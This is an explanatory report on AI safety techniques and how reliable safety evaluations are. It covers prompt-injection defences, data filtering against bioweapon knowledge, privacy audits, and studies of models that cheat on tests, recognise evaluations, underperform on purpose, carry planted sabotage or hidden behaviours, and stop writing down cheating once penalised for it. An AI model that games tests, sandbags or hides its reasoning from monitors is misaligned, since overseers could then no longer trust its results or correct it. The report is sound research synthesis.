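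This protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the software tracks the values correctly, and that somebody wrote a suitable policy. It doesn't stop a false document from producing a false summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a subset of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes them hard to analyse before they run and prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow.

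CaMeL also completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without protection. An agent cannot plan everything in advance if, for example, the user says "do what this email asks". *AgentSys* (2026) reported a much greater loss. In its tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. It also processed more than twice as much text as two other system-level defences. *AgentSys* was promoting its own system, and the two tests may have used different models and settings, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

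Much of the loss probably comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. In banking, the account number often comes from a bill, which an attacker could have written. A real agent could ask the user to approve such payments, but users who see many requests may approve them without reading them.

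Other designs lose less performance on ordinary tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites IPIGuard, which kept attack success below 1% while the agent completed 67.7% of ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language for agents, with a proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results except where the programmer allows it. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two attacks show that the proof does not rule out everything the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

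### Dangerous knowledge

To keep a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon, a developer can train it to refuse questions about such weapons, or suppress the knowledge after the main training, and then test whether the model still answers. Or the developer can remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model has less chance to learn the material. The choice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

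O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on full data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared many of them. Filtering increased training compute by less than 1%.

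The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Each question had four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model assesses each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

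The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the other version. A developer with only these results would have had little reason to prefer either method.

Further training revealed the difference. Training on general text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. The first tests had measured whether the models gave the answers, which is weak evidence of whether the knowledge was absent or hidden.

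Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They answered well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper before the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems unsuited to general bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as speculation.

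### What the follow-up experiments found

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

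Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, models whose training data had been filtered by word refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and still answered ordinary questions. Models whose data had been filtered by document refused medical and ordinary questions almost equally often.

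Other experiments found filtering much easier to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as its test topic, and measured how much further training a filtered model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, a model filtered by document needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Filtering by word raised this to 230,000. Glarou and Jaggi then added a step to the main training that repeatedly pushed the model towards worse predictions on some of the removed documents. This had little effect on general ability and raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the text used in the main training.

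The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is partly due to different tests. Predicting medical papers may depend largely on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, while answering specialist questions requires facts. The models also differed in size and subject. A claim that a filter "resists tampering" should therefore specify what the attacker was trying to recover. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their attacks only set a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

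Models of biological sequences are another test, because developers often release them openly after training them without data on viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes with and without this data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The effect grew with model size. But further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, and this cost about $80 in computing for the largest model.

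An attacker may not need all the removed data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Training it on some of these viral species quickly restored its ability to predict the sequences of close relatives that the researchers had held back, but the recovery was much weaker for more distant relatives.

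Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the effect of even the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless question set and its accompanying documents cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The protection is much weaker if the material is already public.

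Filtering, like keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought, works by withholding something from training, so it needs evidence that none of the withheld material got in. Companies rarely publish that evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. "Harmful content" can also mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for harmful content, but the categories it lists are mainly personal data and sexual material. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

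### Training data that leaks

A model can reveal the data it learned from. It may repeat somebody's address, or respond to a medical record in a way that shows the record was in the training set. Differential privacy limits this through the training method. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

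$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When $\delta$ is zero, differential privacy guarantees that no result is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as probable with a given record in the training data as without it. This limits how much any attack can reveal about whether the record was included. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that the data includes a certain person, a model trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise this to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no protection. A small positive $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions.

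The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence each step and then adds random noise. The privacy guarantee assumes that the developer has correctly defined one person's record. If a person appears in ten records and the developer treats each as a separate person, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 10 for that person, and the limit on the likelihood ratio rises from about 3 to about 22,000. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a model from learning general facts, such as a link between smoking and cancer, that let people draw conclusions about a smoker who was never in the data.

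The noise makes models less accurate. In 2022, De and colleagues reached a then-record 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and no outside data. The undefended classifier in the adversarial-example study scored 95% on the same task.

Some developers avoid this loss by using measures that come with no guarantee. Beam's developers, for example, removed duplicate passages from their data because models tend to memorise repeated text. Researchers test such measures with trial attacks, in which they try to guess whether particular records were in the training data. A low success rate is reassuring only if the attack was strong and the researchers checked the results for the most vulnerable people. An attack that does little better than chance on average can still identify the few people whose records are unusual.

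In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr retested five of these defences. They used stronger attacks, concentrated on the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the original tests had. None of the five could compete with a well-tuned version of differentially private training. This built-in protection added so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, but it worked better in the tests than its proof could show.

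### Testing the software behind a proof

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. Trial attacks are a good way to find these mistakes, because differential privacy limits how well any attack can do, and an attack that exceeds the limit is evidence of a mistake.

Suppose a developer claims an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, with a negligible $\delta$. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it. An attack then guesses "present" for 300 of the first group and 100 of the second, a ratio of 3. If the claim were true, the expected ratio would be at most $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$. Random error could not plausibly explain the gap, so either the program or the proof is wrong.

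In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested an open-source training program that seemed to outperform the best existing methods by a factor of 30. They found, with 99.9999999% confidence, that it did not meet its stated privacy guarantee. They describe errors in differential privacy programs and proofs as surprisingly common and often very hard to detect.

An audit of this kind is much better at refuting a privacy claim than at confirming one, since an attack may fail only because it is weak. Modern private software often chains many components together, and an audit based only on inputs and outputs also cannot identify which one failed. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) introduces a method that also uses information from inside the program, so that developers can find where and why the program departs from the proof.

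### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more of an AI system's effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. They say developers of systems above some level of risk or capability should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. They propose three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

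Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine level in a town's water. The world model would contain equations for the pumps, pipes and chemical reactions, and the specification might require the chlorine level to stay between two limits. The proof would cover every situation the model allows, including those no tester thought to try. It could therefore support a much stronger claim about a rare failure than any practical number of test runs.

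The main objection is that such a proof covers the formal model, not the harm. The water may become unsafe while the proof remains valid if a pipe corrodes in a way the equations leave out, or if the water contains lead and the specification mentions only chlorine. Leveson's argument about formal verification of ordinary software also applies.

Developers can partly answer the objection by making the world model cautious, for example by allowing for any sensor error up to 5%. The proof would then hold for all errors within that range. Someone still has to measure whether real sensors stay within 5%, but testing a sensor is much easier than observing a catastrophe that happens once in a million years.

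This answer works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because the assistant's harms may depend on what a reader believes or does after a conversation, and nobody has equations for that. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their research could plausibly produce usable guarantees for AI systems that remain competitive with systems without them. Their paper sets out a research programme but does not demonstrate such a guarantee for a general-purpose model.

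## Experiments on the accuracy of AI safety evaluations

Nobody has yet proved that a general-purpose assistant is safe, so developers rely heavily on tests of the finished model. Researchers have started to measure how accurate those tests are by scoring the same results under different rules, repeating a test with more skilled testers, or planting a fault in a model to see whether auditors find it. Larger tests would reduce some of the errors they have found, but many of the biggest errors are systematic and would remain.

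### One set of results, three scores

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's ability to do software work by its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, code that Sol hid in its intermediate submissions revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

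| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded these attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the confidence interval around the lowest spans only a factor of eight, so the scoring rule affected the result more than chance did.

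Counting cheating as failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because the model might also be able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Both discarding the attempts and counting them as failures require METR to notice the cheating.

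More tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to count cheating. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would help more. Different instructions might also help, because METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

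Scoring rules usually matter less than this. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. More tasks would narrow that range. After Anthropic improved its cheating detection for Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases of cheating on each of two benchmarks, which lowered one score from 53.1% to 53.0% and the other from 83.97% to 83.73%.

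Many safety tests use another language model as the judge, which adds a different kind of scoring error. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic warned about these judges in a November 2026 post on safety evaluations. They may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it still contains harmful instructions.

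These errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge flags

$$0.8\times0.001+0.05\times0.999\approx 5.08\%$$

of them. If none are harmful, it flags 5%. A large enough test can measure the difference between 5.08% and 5%, but the tester also has to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Otherwise they cannot tell the harmful model from the harmless one.

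Testers can estimate a judge's error rates by having experts grade a sample of the same answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* for a judge that graded replies to teenagers with mental health problems. The judge gave the same grade as the expert on 77% of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be from about 58% to 90%. More expert grading would narrow this range but would not make the judge more accurate.

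### When testers do not try hard enough

Weak elicitation can cause tests of dangerous capabilities to produce false passes. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes cybersecurity tests that Meta ran on one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The post accepts that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, but points out that Meta's tests had not shown this.

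A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. According to the same post, it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores are valid, but they apply to different situations. The higher score is a better guide to how useful the model is to a programmer, who can often try several times and keep the best result. If a failed attempt would set off an alarm, an intruder may get only one, so the lower score is more relevant.

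Testers can also uncover more of a model's capabilities by training it further, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they undid circuit breaking. A tester who only asks an open-weight model questions may therefore badly underestimate what it can do for an attacker.

Weak elicitation is most dangerous when a developer wants to show that a model lacks some skill. A second team with different methods may get a higher score, but a third team might do better still.

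### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching the chain of thought for comments such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote. (Alignment here means acting as the developer intends.)

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that such comments had become more common during a part of o3's training that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI reports that the share of alignment test runs with such a comment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The awareness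 also affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

Taken at face value, a recognition rate of 20.6% would make a test understate failures only slightly. Suppose a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and this happens in a random 20.6% of runs. Failures will then be 1.26 times as common in use as in the test, so 3,000 trials without a failure will put an upper bound of about 0.13% on the failure rate in use, instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises a random 99% of tests, the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the trials put no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

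The danger is therefore that a model is aware of being tested but does not write this down, or that it is aware mainly in the tests that matter. Even written signs of awareness can be easy to miss. During training, o3 began to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or scoring it, and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this.

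OpenAI also looked for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it might be scored or monitored, whether or not it has concluded that it is in a test. In one experiment, the researchers told the model either that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment or that scoring below it would. As training went on, reasoning about being in a test became much more common only in the first case, where the model had a reason to underperform. In a test where the model could falsify records of values that exceeded a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

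Alignment training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% at the end of capability training to 58.3% at release. In a test where the model would lose some of its capabilities if it scored high, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

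Although the last result looks like a great success, OpenAI's researchers think the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. They were still working on ways to tell these apart. More runs of the same test would estimate the 0.7% more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between the explanations.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. In several of OpenAI's tests, metagaming became more common while misbehaviour stayed high or increased. Sometimes the model correctly recognised an alignment test but wrongly assumed that the tester wanted it to follow harmful instructions. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate, because they may not know whether awareness raised or lowered that rate.

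Some researchers try to make tests harder to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute put real deployment tasks through its testing software and checked whether models could distinguish them from the original data. It reports that models could not do so reliably, although they could still recognise some of the safety scenarios that the software had generated. The institute found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging research. This is encouraging, but the result depended most on the scenarios that models could still recognise.

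Anthropic makes its tests more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real internal work. But Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company still thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had found and reported it. If future models misbehave much less often in tests, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A model that really is safe would also rarely misbehave in tests, and METR argues that an outside tester cannot distinguish the two cases before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

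### Faults that researchers plant on purpose

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit would catch an unsafe model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

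The human auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. Working without a human, the automated auditor exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it averaged across thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A person had to read the worst conversations to find the sabotage.

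The auditors found all three saboteurs, which is a good result from a very small sample. If the true detection rate were 37%, they would still find all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$). Planting more faults would give a better estimate, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide or to recognise tests, so even a perfect record on many more of them would not show that auditors can catch a model that does either.

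Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

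With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued each one outside the usual chat format. Without the other model's help, the investigator mostly ignored the technique and did no better than with chat alone.

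Success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours. When models had learned it from examples and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess to it, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

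#### What a clean audit is worth

Alexa Pan, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that a clean alignment assessment is evidence of alignment only to the extent that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model. If an audit never flags an aligned model, the likelihood ratio of a clean result equals the share of misaligned models that the audit misses. The table applies this to AuditBench's rates, assuming a 10% prior probability of misalignment.

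| Audit | Share of faults found | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the tools on the hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Hypothetical audit that finds nearly everything | 95% | 0.6% |

At the detection rates researchers have measured, a clean audit should only modestly lower our estimate of the chance that a model has a fault. If the audit also wrongly flags some sound models, a clean result is even weaker evidence. AuditBench does not measure how often this happens, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the investigator has to make ten guesses every time.

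A weak audit is not evidence that a model is misaligned, and other evidence may support the audit's conclusion. Pan partly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, METR doubted the sensitivity of the alignment assessment because it had missed some minor misbehaviour and evaluation awareness might have weakened it.

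#### Whether repeating an audit helps

If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the fault, five runs would miss it only 11% of the time. But the detection rate varied widely between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If an audit always finds the same faults, about a third of the total, and never finds the rest, running it five times finds no more than running it once.

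Different tools can help more than repetition. Two of them raised the success rate for the hidden scepticism from 1 in 16 to 15 in 16. But extra tools can also mislead the investigator. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit, it relied on them too much, questioned the model less, and succeeded in only 30.9% of runs.

These detection rates may not apply to audits of real models. The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a developer's own auditors could do much better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small part of the model in a way researchers can often detect. On the other hand, real models have not been specially trained to avoid admitting most of their faults, which may make those faults easier to find.

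Other experiments give a similarly wide range of results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which human teams did the auditing. In the first, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the second, testers who could only exchange text with the models could not identify which models deliberately scored low.

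### Whether written reasoning reveals misbehaviour

Developers who rely on a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour need to measure its monitorability, especially if a design rule may have failed. This happened at OpenAI when graders accidentally scored some models' reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a set of tests built at OpenAI to measure monitorability. In each test, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's output and tries to identify something about the first model's behaviour. Scoring the monitor requires the right answer, which the researchers get in one of three ways.

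In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, they might add a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model then chooses A much more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should find signs of this in the model's reasoning.

In a process test, the model gets a problem that has only a few known solutions. For example, every correct solution to a mathematics problem might use one of two theorems. If the model answers correctly, it must have used one of these theorems, and the monitor looks for that theorem.

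In an outcome-property test, the result itself shows what the model did. For example, researchers might set a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the program passes its checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of runs with misbehaviour that it flags by the share of runs without misbehaviour that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. A monitor that is right on 99% of each kind of run scores 0.98 however rare misbehaviour is, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But the score does not measure what share of alarms will be false. If 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, half of that monitor's alarms will be false.

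They found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that had access only to the model's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The researchers also trained some models to obscure their reasoning, and the tests detected the change. This is good evidence that the tests can detect a large loss of monitorability, though the models trained this way were simple.

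#### What the re-examination found

In August 2026, other researchers re-examined the tests OpenAI had released. They found one problem with the number of usable questions and another with the supposedly right answers.

Suppose a model chooses answer B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with a hint that points to B. At least half of its B answers with the hint must be due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets a perfect score for finding real cases if it reports the hint's influence in at least half of them. If the hint had raised the rate only from 30% to 31%, flagging one B answer in 31 would be enough. That is far too easy, so the method discards questions on which the hint has little effect.

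The researchers tried this with three small reasoning models and three sets of questions. On average, 19% to 24% of 90 competition mathematics problems passed the filter, as did 16% to 17% of 445 science questions and only 3% to 5% of 500 other mathematics problems. A score could therefore rest on as few as 15 questions. Adding questions would reduce the random error, but comparisons between models would still be unfair because different questions pass the filter for each model.

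The second problem was that some "impossible" programming tasks had honest solutions. OpenAI's method creates these tasks by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor and using the result as the maximum length. For one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. Under the test's rules, this still counted as cheating, so a monitor that correctly reported an honest solution would lose marks.

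Some other limits were so extreme that the model treated them as mistakes by the user. When the limit was 20 characters, it raised the limit to 2,000 and wrote an ordinary solution. Changing the test is probably still cheating, but it is a less clear case than the designers intended.

The researchers ran 750 attempts, and 72 passed all the checks. One researcher read these 72 and sorted them by hand. Counting only unjustified cheating raised the monitorability score by about 17 percentage points on the two groups of tasks that limited program length. In one of the groups that limited running time, every program that passed was honest, so there was no cheating for a monitor to detect.

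Better tasks or careful checking by people would reduce these labelling errors, but more attempts would only repeat them. The results also came from a few models, and another might solve fewer of the tasks honestly. The results are a good reason to distrust small differences in these scores, but not to dismiss Guan and colleagues' finding that access to a model's reasoning helps monitors a great deal.

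Process tests can have a similar problem. If a model finds a valid solution that the experts did not list, the monitor may lose marks for not finding a listed one. These tests also use only correct answers, so they measure how often the monitor finds a method the model used, but not how often it reports one the model did not use.

### Whether a score measures safety

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test provides evidence about the real-world property it is meant to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe their review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, in which about half of the papers did not clearly define what their benchmark was meant to measure. Terms such as "harmlessness" are hard to define, but without a definition nobody can tell whether a score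 applies to a particular use.

Yu and colleagues found related problems in 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative rather than exact.

| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks that the designers already knew about | 81% |
| Uses pass-or-fail rates as the main or only measure | 79% |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
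| Tests isolated exchanges rather than longer conversations | 68% |

A fixed set of prompts makes models easy to compare, and testing for known risks is fine if the designers say which risks they left out. The designers did this for only 34% of the benchmarks. Pass-or-fail rates also count a rude reply and detailed instructions for a weapon as equal failures, unless someone weights failures by potential harm. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels.

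Similar scores can also hide very different risks. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that the model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They estimate that 0.05% of real requests concern self-harm and 5.93% concern sexual content. The formula then gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and 1 unrefused request for sexual content in 110. (Their paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

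This calculation estimates exposure rather than harm, because it still treats every refusal as safe and every other reply as unsafe. Anthropic criticised that assumption in its November 2026 post. A model that refuses to discuss suicide will get a perfect score on a test of refusals, but it will fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. A larger test of the same kind would make the model look safer. To correct the error, testers have to grade what the reply says, and Anthropic also recommends measuring how often models refuse harmless requests.

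High scores can be ambiguous too. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that models scored near the top in scenarios testing for harmful content and deliberate underperformance. It attributes this either to current models handling these situations well or to scenarios that need improvement. Running more scenarios of the same difficulty would not show which explanation is right, but harder ones might.

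Testing single exchanges can miss harm that develops gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user, so that it can adapt its questions to the answers, and failing the model under test if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. This is closer to real use, provided that the simulated user behaves like a real one. The failure rates are not comparable with those from single exchanges, because a model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn will fail almost 10% of five-turn conversations.

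Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many sets of evaluations as limited indicators of capability or safety. The 2026 post goes further by saying what testers should do about these limits. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company's priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, check AI judges against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends using new and varied questions, because a model may have seen the old ones in training.

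These recommendations are sensible, but reported uncertainty usually covers only random error. A tester can get a narrow confidence interval around a refusal rate by asking enough questions, even if refusals don't keep anybody safe. Kaur's condition that results must generalise beyond the test items is also hard to check from test results alone. It requires comparing scores with what happens when people use the model, and Yu and colleagues found that few benchmarks attempt anything like this. MEDFAIR does, by connecting its measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance.

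## Case reports: training rules and isolated test environments that failed unnoticed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their design measures had failed without their staff noticing. In some cases, graders saw a model's chain of thought despite a rule against it. In others, models could reach the internet from test environments that staff believed were offline.

### Why graders should not see the reasoning

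Models that write out their reasoning sometimes write down plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model trained to complete unfinished programs so that they passed automatic tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training tasks. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and actions and flagged the cheating, which was often easy because the model wrote things like "Let's hack". A monitor that read only the actions caught much less. Each time, OpenAI's staff fixed the bugs that made the cheating possible, and the cheating died down.

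OpenAI tried lowering a model's score in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model cheated less often than one trained without the penalty, and completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the model had stopped writing down what it intended. In one example, a model trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, and then did so. A penalised model wrote at length about where a counter in the program might be going wrong, and then rewrote the test so that it would always pass.

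The monitor in this experiment could read only the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to isolate the penalty's effect. A monitor that also saw the rewritten test would probably have caught the cheating, so the result doesn't show that penalised models can cheat undetected in general. But it does make a fall in flagged cheating hard to interpret, because the model was both cheating less and hiding it better, and the monitor's count alone could not separate the two.

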